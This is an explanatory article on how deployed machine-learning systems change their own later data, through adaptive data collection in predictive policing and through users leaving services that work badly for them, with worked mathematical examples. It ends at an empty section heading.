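# Adaptive data collection and performance-dependent participation as causes of distribution shift

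## How can a deployed system change the data it later receives?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it meets in use, and it can make a model that did well in testing do badly once deployed. Classical treatments attribute the shift to changes in the outside world, such as changing seasons or aging populations, but a deployed system can also cause it. A bank that lends by a model's scores sees repayments only from the people it lent to. A voice assistant that mishears an accent loses users who speak with it, and therefore their speech data. Researchers call this kind of shift performative or endogenous. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced", and a plainer name is "deployment-induced shift".

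A deployed system can change the data it later receives through adaptive data collection, which means using earlier data or an earlier model's results to decide where to gather new data. It can also do so through performance-dependent participation, which means that people use a service more or less depending on how well it works for them.

The worry that predictions can change what they predict is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so become wrong. Standard machine learning theory developed without this idea and assumes that predictions don't affect the source of the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a general framework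 that drops this assumption.

### Models, losses and kinds of shift

A predictive model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. It uses the features of a case, x, which describe it, to predict an unknown outcome or label, y. A bank's model might use an applicant's income and past debts to estimate the chance of default. The loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training means choosing θ so that the average loss is low on past cases with known outcomes. Deployment means using the model on new cases, usually making decisions based on its output. Retraining means fitting θ again on newer data, and is the usual response when performance drops.

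The data distribution, P(X,Y), describes how often each combination of features X and outcome Y occurs. It factors as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
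- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a pneumonia outbreak, the example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), more people have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. After 2020, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes, a pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors used to label bacterial pneumonia might instead get the label COVID-19 pneumonia.

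Label shift is easy to confuse with concept shift because both change P(Y|X). During an outbreak, for example, a cough is a stronger sign of pneumonia than it was in August. But under label shift the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, so someone who knows the new class proportions can correct for the shift by reweighting the model's outputs. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that may decline to answer when unsure, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753 when out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic. Reweighting by the exact new proportions brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes was worse. At what the study grades as 10% severity, the system declined every request after recalibration.

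### Shifts from outside and shifts from the system

The same kind of shift can have different causes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give examples from hospitals in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not the hospital uses a model, so that shift has an external cause. A triage model may itself cause a covariate shift by changing which patients arrive without changing the relation between their symptoms and their illnesses. A model that predicts readmission can cause a concept shift. When it flags a patient, the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well, so the same features are now associated with a different outcome.

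In *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024) expect label shift to be much more common than concept shift for images and text. They reason that label shift requires only a change in which images come in, while concept shift would require people to change how they label an image.

A deployed system can act on its later data by three routes.

A deployed system can change which cases enter the record. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and an employer learns about the skills only of people it hired. Crime data similarly depend on where police patrol. The population may stay the same while the observed part of it changes. Adaptive data collection also affects which cases are recorded. In active learning, developers seek labels for the cases about which the current model is most uncertain; in dynamic benchmarking,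 they build each new test set to challenge earlier models. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes the population that results from deploying a model from the part of it whose outcomes are observed, and proves that retraining on the observed part alone can go wrong.

A deployed system can change who takes part in its later data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes speech-recognition products that work better for native speakers than for others. Non-native speakers stop using the product, the next model learns from the remaining users, and its errors on non-native speech get worse. The operator may find this hard to notice because the users who left no longer appear in the data. A similar loop can occur in college admissions when a group with low acceptance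 rates stops applying.

A deployed system's predictions can change the outcomes they are about. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak describe a case in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient dies. In both cases, the prediction helps cause the predicted outcome. The readmission model has the opposite effect, since a successful warning prevents the readmission. As a result, a harmful model can appear accurate when evaluated, and a useful one inaccurate.

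### Five feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system's output returns to it as input. Pagan and colleagues followed a decision through the whole pipeline, from selecting a person from the population to retraining the model, and found five places where the decision could feed back in. The resulting classification covered the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example | Route |
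|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant | Who takes part |
| Model | Which cases join the training or test data | A lender sees repayment only on loans it made | Which cases enter the record |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate leads to default | Which outcomes occur |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news moves a reader's opinion | Which outcomes occur, at one remove |
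| Feature | The recorded description of a person | A default lowers a credit score | No clean match |

The individual loop fits under outcomes because a reader whose opinion has changed will click on different things. The feature loop is harder to place. When a bank grants a loan and the borrower defaults, the borrower's credit score drops. The change starts with an outcome, but the next model receives it as an altered description of the borrower. People can also alter their own descriptions on purpose. A student who drills for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college sets off a feature loop, while one who learns the material sets off an individual loop. Pagan and colleagues call both adversarial because the student acts to get a better decision, and they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

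Several loops can run at once, and lending can involve all five. Loops are not always harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested than the other in the item on offer. In the version with a sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps, though the assumption about newcomers probably explains much of this decline. In the version with a feature loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, but recording their clicks gradually eliminated the bias.

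### A fixed model whose accuracy moves

Suppose a phone app sorts photographs of plants into flowers and ferns. It gets 90% of the flowers right and 60% of the ferns. The two are equally common, so its measured accuracy is 75%. Nobody alters the app, but the mix of photographs changes in the next round according to how well the app did on each class.

Demirel and colleagues simulate such a change with a softmax rule, which turns any list of numbers into shares that add up to one. They use it to test an add-on that corrects for the shift. If aᵢ is the model's accuracy on class i, then

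next share of class i = exp(aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/τ).

When τ is negative, classes grow if the model does badly on them, as happens when developers collect data where the model fails. Those classes shrink when τ is positive, as happens when people leave because the model serves them badly.

When τ = −0.3, the flowers get a weight of exp(−3) ≈ 0.050 and the ferns exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 27% flowers and 73% ferns. The app is still right on 90% of the flowers and 60% of the ferns, so its measured accuracy is 0.27 × 90% + 0.73 × 60%, or about 68%. When τ = +0.3, the shares swap to 73% flowers and 27% ferns, and measured accuracy is about 82%.

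The same app's overall accuracy has fallen seven points in one case and risen seven in the other. An operator who watched only that figure would look for a fault in the first case, where the developers are doing something sensible. In the second, the operator would see an improvement when the fern enthusiasts have just left. Reporting accuracy for each class avoids both mistakes, because the figures stay at 90% and 60% throughout, and their equally weighted average stays at 75%. This works only if the shift is a pure label shift. If the developers look for especially difficult ferns, accuracy on ferns will fall too.

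The effect is stronger when τ is closer to zero. At ±0.3, a 30-point gap in accuracy produces shares in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The ratio rises to about 20 to 1 at ±0.1, or a split of 95% to 5%. Demirel and colleagues tuned τ to produce initial drops in accuracy of 2, 5 and 10%, so the plant app's seven-point drop falls between their moderate and high settings.

They describe the rule as a modelling choice, and it is a rather crude account of people leaving. It ignores how common each class is now, whereas real departures start from the users a service already has. If a model were equally accurate on two classes, the rule would make them equally common in the next round, even if one had started at 1% of the data. The arithmetic about measured accuracy would still hold for any process that changed the class shares by the same amount.

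### The distribution map

The plant app also illustrates the distribution map, the central concept in the framework of Perdomo and colleagues. A distribution map takes a model with parameters θ and returns D(θ), the data distribution that arises once that model is in use. If disappointed users leave, the map returns a stream of photographs with 27% ferns for the present app. For a better app that is right on 90% of both classes, it returns an even mix.

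Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which the map returns the same data distribution for every model. Otherwise, θ affects the expected loss through both the model's predictions and the data on which it makes them. A developer who compares two candidate models on last month's data therefore misses how each model would change the data it receives.

The map can change the features, the outcomes or both, and it doesn't specify the mechanism. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count this simplicity as a virtue, though it comes from some strong assumptions. In the basic version, the same model always produces the same data distribution, whatever the operator deployed before. The basic version also doesn't specify how long the data take to change. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that traffic may settle within hours of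 new route advice, while loan applicants may need years to work out how to respond to a new scoring model. Later versions account for slow responses by making the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. The basic map also depends on the model's exact parameters, but people outside the company rarely know these, and most react to the decisions they receive.

Outside causes are missing as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real shifts are rarely all of one sort, and they write the data at time t as a mixture:

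Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

Here Pₜ is a distribution that changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, is its weight. If αₜ is 0.25, a quarter of the data comes from Pₜ and the rest from the response to the model. The mixture reduces to the framework of Perdomo and colleagues when αₜ is 0, and to the classical setting, in which the model has no influence on the data, when αₜ is 1.

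Nobody seems to have measured a distribution map in full. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that built one by deploying a series of real models and recording the data that followed each. Such a record would cover only the models deployed, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. Most experiments instead take a fixed real dataset and add an assumed rule for how people respond, much as Demirel and colleagues did with the softmax.

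## Why can patrol data send police back to the same neighbourhood?

A police department records the crimes it learns about, and officers notice more crime where they spend more time. If the department also uses those records to plan patrols, each day's patrols influence the data used to plan the next day's. Predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen and sends officers there, is therefore a form of adaptive data collection. Researchers have a simple mathematical model of it and, unusually for this subject, some field evidence.

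### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police. They made the estimate by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey on drug use. By this estimate, the rate of drug use varied little across the city. But police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, one in West Oakland and one around International Boulevard, as in the places outside them.

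Lum and Isaac then fed the city's drug-crime records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police departments. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and forecasts the rate of crime in each:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is a constant background rate for the square, and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded incidents there. Each incident immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks likely for a while. The formula doesn't include race or income, but because it relies on recorded incidents, it forecasts recorded crime.

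If Oakland's police had followed the forecasts throughout 2011, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing for drug crime at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. This disparity came from a skew already in the records, not from feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in each targeted square, and they added the extra incidents to the data for later forecasts. The forecasts for targeted squares then diverged increasingly from those for the rest of the city. The original records were real, but the patrols were simulated.

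One objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live, so the health survey may put drug crime in the wrong places. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, because extra discoveries in targeted squares would distort even a record that started out perfect.

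### An urn for two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. The paper counts an allocation of patrols as successful if each area's share of the patrols equals its share of the crime.

In the model, an urn holds one red ball for each recorded incident in area A and one black ball for each in area B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. Crime in the area the officer doesn't visit goes unrecorded. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that an officer who visits an area finds crime at exactly the area's true rate.

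Let both areas have the same crime rate λ, and let s be the red share of the urn. The chance of a new red ball today is sλ, and the chance of a new black ball is (1 − s)λ. So when a ball does arrive, it is red with probability

sλ / (sλ + (1 − s)λ) = s.

The probability that the new ball is red equals the share of red balls already in the urn. On average, the share therefore stays the same, whatever its current value, and has no tendency to move toward the correct value of one half. Chance can still change the share, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and eventually it settles.

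This is a Pólya urn. If it starts with a red balls and b black ones, the long-run red share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(a, b), whose density at x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. With one ball of each colour, this density is flat, so the officer is as likely to end up spending about 5% of days in A as about 50%. A longer starting record makes the long-run share more predictable. With 609 red balls and 379 black, the draw has a mean of 61.6% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so the officer will keep favouring A by roughly the original margin indefinitely, even though the two areas are equally safe.

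In 2022 Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on synthetic crimes scattered uniformly at random, and sent simulated police to the ten areas with the highest forecasts. Clear hotspots had formed by the 48th day, but they did not form when the researchers removed the feedback.

### A small difference in crime

Now let the crime rates be 10% in A and 11% in B. The chance that a new ball is black, given that one arrives, becomes

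0.11(1 − s) / (0.10s + 0.11(1 − s)).

The odds that the next record comes from B are 1.1 times the odds of drawing a B ball from the urn. If the urn starts even, 52.4% of new records come from B, which is B's true share of the crime. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the visits and supplies 54.8% of the new records. At 90% of the balls, it supplies 90.8%. B's share of the new records exceeds its share of the old ones at every point short of 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of the urn approaches 100% with probability 1, so all the patrols eventually go to B because its crime rate is one percentage point higher.

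The theorem gives the long-run limit but not the time needed to approach it, which is very long when the rates are this close. Ignoring chance, B's record grows as the 1.1th power of A's, so if the two start equal, A's must grow about a thousandfold before B's is twice as long. Systems that discount or drop old incidents shift faster, because their records stop growing and each new incident keeps its weight. PredPol does both, since the aftershocks in its model fade and it trains on a limited window of data.

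### Incidents that residents report

In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it didn't forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. A burglary victim, by contrast, usually calls the police, regardless of where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues therefore distinguish discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police.

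Take true rates of 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, so that A should get 25% of the patrols, and give discovered and reported incidents a weight of one half each. Reports come in from both areas every day. Discoveries come only from the area with the officer. The expected additions to the record are then:

- After a visit to A, 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B.
- After a visit to B, 0.05 for A and 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 for B.

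If A gets a share x of the visits, its expected addition per day is 0.10x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.05 + 0.05x. The addition for both areas together is 0.35 − 0.10x. The urn settles when A's share of the new records equals its share of the visits:

x = (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.35 − 0.10x), or x² − 3x + 0.5 = 0.

The root between 0 and 1 is (3 − √7)/2, so Area A ends up with about 17.7% of the patrols, although it has a quarter of the crime. The starting records no longer affect the share the urn reaches. Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much the result depends on discoveries.

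| Weight on discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% |
| 25% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 75% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

Reports help most when the two areas have similar crime rates. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and reports and discoveries are weighted equally, A gets 46.4% of the patrols, close to the 47.6% that would match its share of crime. With discoveries alone, it would get none. Ensign and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because a department has little need of a forecast when crime is about the same everywhere, and the error grows when the areas differ more.

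They also ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They used the region with the most recorded drug incidents (609), the region with the second most (379), and a region picked at random (7). These counts set the number of balls each region started with, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate how PredPol discounts older data. They simulated crime at the rates implied by the health survey, which were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first region therefore had 87 times as many records as the third, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated crime. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% when paired with the second region and 61.0% when paired with the third.

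With discovered incidents only, the urn model came to send every patrol to the first region over 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days. With reported incidents included at equal weight, it settled on an allocation that was still wrong, but by much less. The formula gives the first region a share of about 60% against the second and 66% against the third, so the errors are roughly three and five percentage points.

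Ensign and colleagues then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, trained each day on the latest 180 days of incidents, and ran 300 simulations of one year each. The forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the correct shares, even when the data included many reported incidents.

### Discounting what the patrol was likely to find

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the data going into the forecasting software but not the software itself. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and finds crime on a tenth of the days in each. The record shows 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, a nine-to-one ratio that comes entirely from the patrols. If the department discards each incident from A with probability 90% and each from B with probability 10%, about nine remain from each area.

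In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after every discovery and adding the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. A new red ball then needs a visit to A (probability s), a crime (λ_A) and a black second ball (1 − s). The two chances are

red: s · λ_A · (1 − s), and black: (1 − s) · λ_B · s.

The factor s(1 − s) appears in both expressions and cancels from their ratio, which is λ_A to λ_B however patrols are divided. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, 52.4% of new records come from B whether the officer goes there 50% or 90% of the time, so the urn settles on the correct proportions.

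The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey statistics, keeps all 100 records instead of discarding 82. It divides each observation by the probability of making it, so the 90 incidents in A count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B as 10/0.1 = 100. In general, if a visit happens with probability s and finds crime at rate λ, weighting it by 1/s makes its average contribution s · λ · (1/s) = λ. The drawback of this method, called inverse-probability weighting, is that each incident in B now counts as ten, so a few more or fewer incidents there by chance can change the estimate a lot.

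Only incidents that officers discover need this correction, because residents call whether or not an officer is near. With the correction, the Oakland urns converged to the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around them.

Both versions need every area to have some known chance of a visit. An area that officers never enter supplies no incidents to weight, much as a refused loan applicant supplies no repayment record. Ensign and colleagues met this condition by having the simulated officer toss a weighted coin, but PredPol as sold picked the squares with the highest forecasts. Officers also pass through other squares, but nobody has assigned those visits a probability. To use the correction, a department would have to send some patrols at random and record the probability of each.

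### When discovery and reporting don't follow crime

Everything so far depends on the assumption that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solutions might not work if it is false.

The assumption is doubtful for reporting. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but residents of A report half of it and residents of B report all of it. A system that learns from reports alone will give A a third of the patrols. Adding perfectly corrected discoveries, weighted equally with reports, would raise A's share to 43%, still short of half. No weighting by patrol probability can close the gap, because it comes from how much residents report rather than from where police patrol.

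Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem by simulating crimes in Bogotá and keeping only a share of them in each district, to match how often victims there go to the police. According to the summary in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), two different forecasting models both predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less. The simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback loop. PredPol said it used victims' reports and left out arrests, and it had good reason to, but this removes only the error that comes from arrest data, not the error that comes from differences in how often victims report.

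The amount of crime officers find in an area may not reflect how much occurs there either. An officer who knows that a square is on the day's list may watch people there more closely, and would then find more crime per visit than elsewhere, even if the crime rates were the same. The correction accounts for how often officers visit but not for how closely they watch.

The urn also leaves out deterrence, which is the purpose of sending a patrol. In the earlier example, with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, if a visit prevents 30% of the day's crime and the record consists only of reports, area A ends with 28% of the patrols instead of 25%. The loop now errs in the opposite direction, because patrols make B look safer than it would be without them.

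### What happened on real streets

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured the effect of a forecast on the next day's records in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that their forecasting software, PredPol, used, which changed the squares shown on officers' maps. The software kept computing the list of squares based on the old set of crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare squares on that list when officers were receiving it with squares on it after they stopped receiving it.

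Putting a square on the officers' map lowered serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of 9.3. Calls about gunshots roughly doubled, rising by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though this estimate was only marginally significant. The same patrol can therefore reduce recorded incidents of one crime and increase those of another, and Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. Including burglary would tend to weaken the feedback loop, while including gunshot calls, as this department did, would strengthen it. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the figures describe the effect of listing a square rather than the effect of a measured amount of patrolling.

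These changes occurred in real records, so this is the closest thing to a direct measurement of one cycle of the feedback loop. Jabri didn't check whether later forecasts based on the altered records selected the same squares again.

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice was random, and the officers didn't know which had drawn the map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the trial's arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

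The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm selected the target areas and the other days. Total arrests in each division were about level or slightly lower on the algorithm days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on those days, but the areas also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% on algorithm days compared with 14.9% on the other days.

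I don't think the designs of this trial and the Oakland simulation allow either to refute the other, though people sometimes treat them that way.

The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who were working from the same crime records. Since the maps alternated by day, every incident went into a common history, and any drift over the months would have affected algorithm days and analyst days alike. The trial can therefore show whether an algorithm's map leads to different arrests from an analyst's map that day, but not whether either one gradually concentrates patrols. Its forecasts also used reported burglaries and car thefts, where the feedback loop should be weakest. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to data on arrests or on crimes that officers pursue at their discretion.

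The Markup (2021), a news organisation, obtained some of the forecasts that police departments received in ordinary use, which neither the trial nor the Oakland simulation examined. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted and those it did not. These differences could come from feedback, uneven reporting or real differences in crime, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

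### Recent studies and the policy response

In the newest detailed study, again a simulation, Semsar and colleagues replayed Baltimore's crime records over 300 days from January 2019, under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two together had a 75% chance. They compared PredPol's algorithm with conventional hotspot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest.

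PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But patrols became more unequal across individual neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under maps based on the last month of crime, and in three under maps based on a longer history. An older method can therefore start the same loop, and a method that looks fairer on average over 300 days may not remain fairer.

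The direction of the racial skew depended on which crimes the data covered. PredPol's patrols drifted toward Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and toward White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. The drift could also slow or reverse when the pattern of reported crime changed, whereas in the urn model it grew steadily. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's database as a complete list of crimes, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and left out deterrence, so their results are better evidence of how the algorithms behave than of what happens in Baltimore.

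A review presented in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) found 161 studies with numerical results, but only six were randomised field trials. Their effects on crime ranged from none to moderate. In the Philadelphia trial, marked police cars cut property crime in the forecast areas by 31%, which came to three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. The review covered effects on crime and didn't examine whether patrols shifted towards particular areas over time.

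The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the same workshop that many of the early American programmes have ended or changed their design, while forecasting from crime data has become a common part of everyday police systems. Butt (2026) notes that police services in Canada continue to deploy predictive tools without formal, transparent audits led by government. Amnesty International has called for a ban on AI risk profiling (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). In Britain, the campaign group Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks for independent testing before and during use, and for binding rules on what data police may feed into such systems. Such rules could act on the loop directly, for example by requiring departments to label each incident as discovered or reported and to log where officers were at the time. Without those two facts, nobody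 can apply the correction or check whether it is needed.

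## What happens when people leave a service that works badly for them?

The maker of a voice assistant has less control over its data than a police department, which chooses where to collect it. The assistant is trained on data from whoever keeps using it, and the speakers it mishears tend to leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this loop, and several later studies extend the model. The paper examines what happens to representation disparity, meaning a low average error together with a high error for a small group, when an operator keeps retraining on the people who remain.

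### Counting who stays and who arrives

Time runs in rounds. In each round everyone uses the current model, some people leave, newcomers arrive, and the operator fits the next model to the data of those now present. For group k,

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, Rₖ is their average loss under the current model, and bₖ is the number of newcomers per round. The retention function ν gives the share of users who stay at a given loss, and this share falls as the loss rises. Unlike the softmax rule for the plant app, this rule makes the number of users in each round depend on how many there were in the round before.

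Small differences in retention add up even without retraining. If a group gains b newcomers each round and keeps a constant fraction ν of its users, it levels off at b/(1 − ν) users, where newcomers replace those who leave. A group that keeps 90% of its users each round levels off at ten rounds' worth of newcomers, and one that keeps 80% levels off at five, so with equal numbers of newcomers the first group ends up twice as large.

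Retraining then widens the gap. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users, so each group counts in proportion to its size. As a group shrinks, retraining reduces accuracy for that group to improve it for others, and more of the group's members leave.

### Two groups and one number

Hashimoto and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The model is a single number θ. One group needs it to be −1 and the other needs it to be +1. The loss is the squared distance, a share exp(−loss) of each group stays, and both groups gain equal numbers of newcomers. Training on squared loss returns the mean, so if a share α of the users belongs to the +1 group,

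θ = α · 1 + (1 − α) · (−1) = 2α − 1.

When the groups are the same size, θ is 0 and each group has a loss of 1, so each keeps e⁻¹ of its users, or about 37%. The split stays equal, so it is a fixed point.

Now suppose the +1 group has N + d users and the other has N − d, where d is small. The mean moves to d/N. The +1 group's loss falls to (1 − d/N)², or about 1 − 2d/N, and its retention rises to about e⁻¹(1 + 2d/N). The number who stay is then

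e⁻¹(N + d)(1 + 2d/N) ≈ e⁻¹(N + 3d).

Newcomers add the same amount to both groups, so the surplus d becomes 3d/e, growing by about 10% a round. A split that starts at 55% to 45% reaches about 77% to 23% after twenty rounds. At that point the larger group keeps 80% of its users each round, while the smaller keeps less than 10%. In the long run θ approaches +1. The −1 group never disappears, because newcomers keep trying the service, but its loss approaches 4 and about 98% of its members leave after one round.

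The general condition has the same structure. For K groups of equal size with the same loss R, the equal split is unstable whenever

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| · ρ / K > 1.

Here ν(R) is the fraction of any surplus that stays, and the slope |ν′(R)| measures how sharply retention responds to loss. ρ measures how much training trades one group's loss against another's when the mix changes. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L stacks the gradients of the groups' losses and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If one model suited every group perfectly, all the gradients would be zero at that model, ρ would be zero, and a small gap would shrink to zero. In the example, ρ is 4, K is 2, and both ν and |ν′| equal 1/e, which gives 3/e again.

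Less patient users don't necessarily make this worse. If retention were exp(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay at the equal split. A small gap would then shrink by about a third each round, because nearly everyone would be a newcomer and the newcomers are evenly mixed. A large enough imbalance would still keep growing. If the loss is absolute distance, no retention function can make the equal split stable, because training returns the median, which jumps to the larger group's position as soon as that group has one extra member.

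Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task with two groups of users. Each round, each group gained 1,000 new users and lost a share of its users equal to the model's error rate on that group. One decision boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for one group classifies only half of the other correctly. The groups started with equal sizes and similar accuracy. Random variation was enough to make them diverge, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

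### Training for the worst nearby mixture

An operator who knew which group each user belonged to could simply give the groups equal weight. But few services ask people about their accent or dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose distributionally robust optimisation, which needs no group labels. Instead of minimising the average loss on the observed distribution P, the operator minimises the highest average loss over every distribution Q that lies close to P:

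minimise over θ the largest value of E_Q[loss] with D(Q‖P) ≤ r.

The distance D is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under P of (Q/P − 1)², where Q/P is how many times more common a case is under Q than under P. The radius r limits how different Q may be. If r is large enough for Q to consist of the minority group alone, the worst case is at least as bad as that group's own loss, so keeping the worst case low also keeps the group's loss low. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that for a smallest group with share α, a radius of

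r = (1/α − 1)²

is enough. The radius is 16 for a share of 20%, 81 for 10% and 9,801 for 1%.

A radius of 16 is larger than the group needs. Suppose the minority is 20% of the data and its cases don't overlap with anyone else's. In a distribution containing only the minority, its cases are five times as common as before and all others vanish, so the divergence is 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4. By the same calculation, a radius of 16 also covers a group as small as one user in 17. The extra protection can reduce accuracy for everyone else.

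In practice, the operator picks a threshold, ignores every case with a loss below it, and minimises the squared amount by which the other losses exceed it. This needs only a small change to ordinary training code. In a version of the median example with a 10% minority, ordinary training chooses the majority's position, while robust training chooses a point close to the midpoint. In the classification task, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%, and even a minority that made up 1% of the data still had 75% accuracy.

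The method protects a group over many rounds only if the group's share of users never falls below the α used to set the radius. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a retention rate that guarantees this. For example, if no group keeps more than 90% of its users, half the newcomers belong to the minority, and the minority's share must stay above 20%, keeping 75% of the minority each round is enough. They concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. An operator would have to know the retention function and the mix of newcomers, but the method is meant for operators who don't know who belongs to which group.

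The method also can't separate a badly served minority from mislabelled cases or difficult examples planted by an attacker, because all of them have high losses. If a generally well-served group contains a few very bad cases, training may concentrate on those and neglect the group that needs help. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

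### The autocomplete experiment

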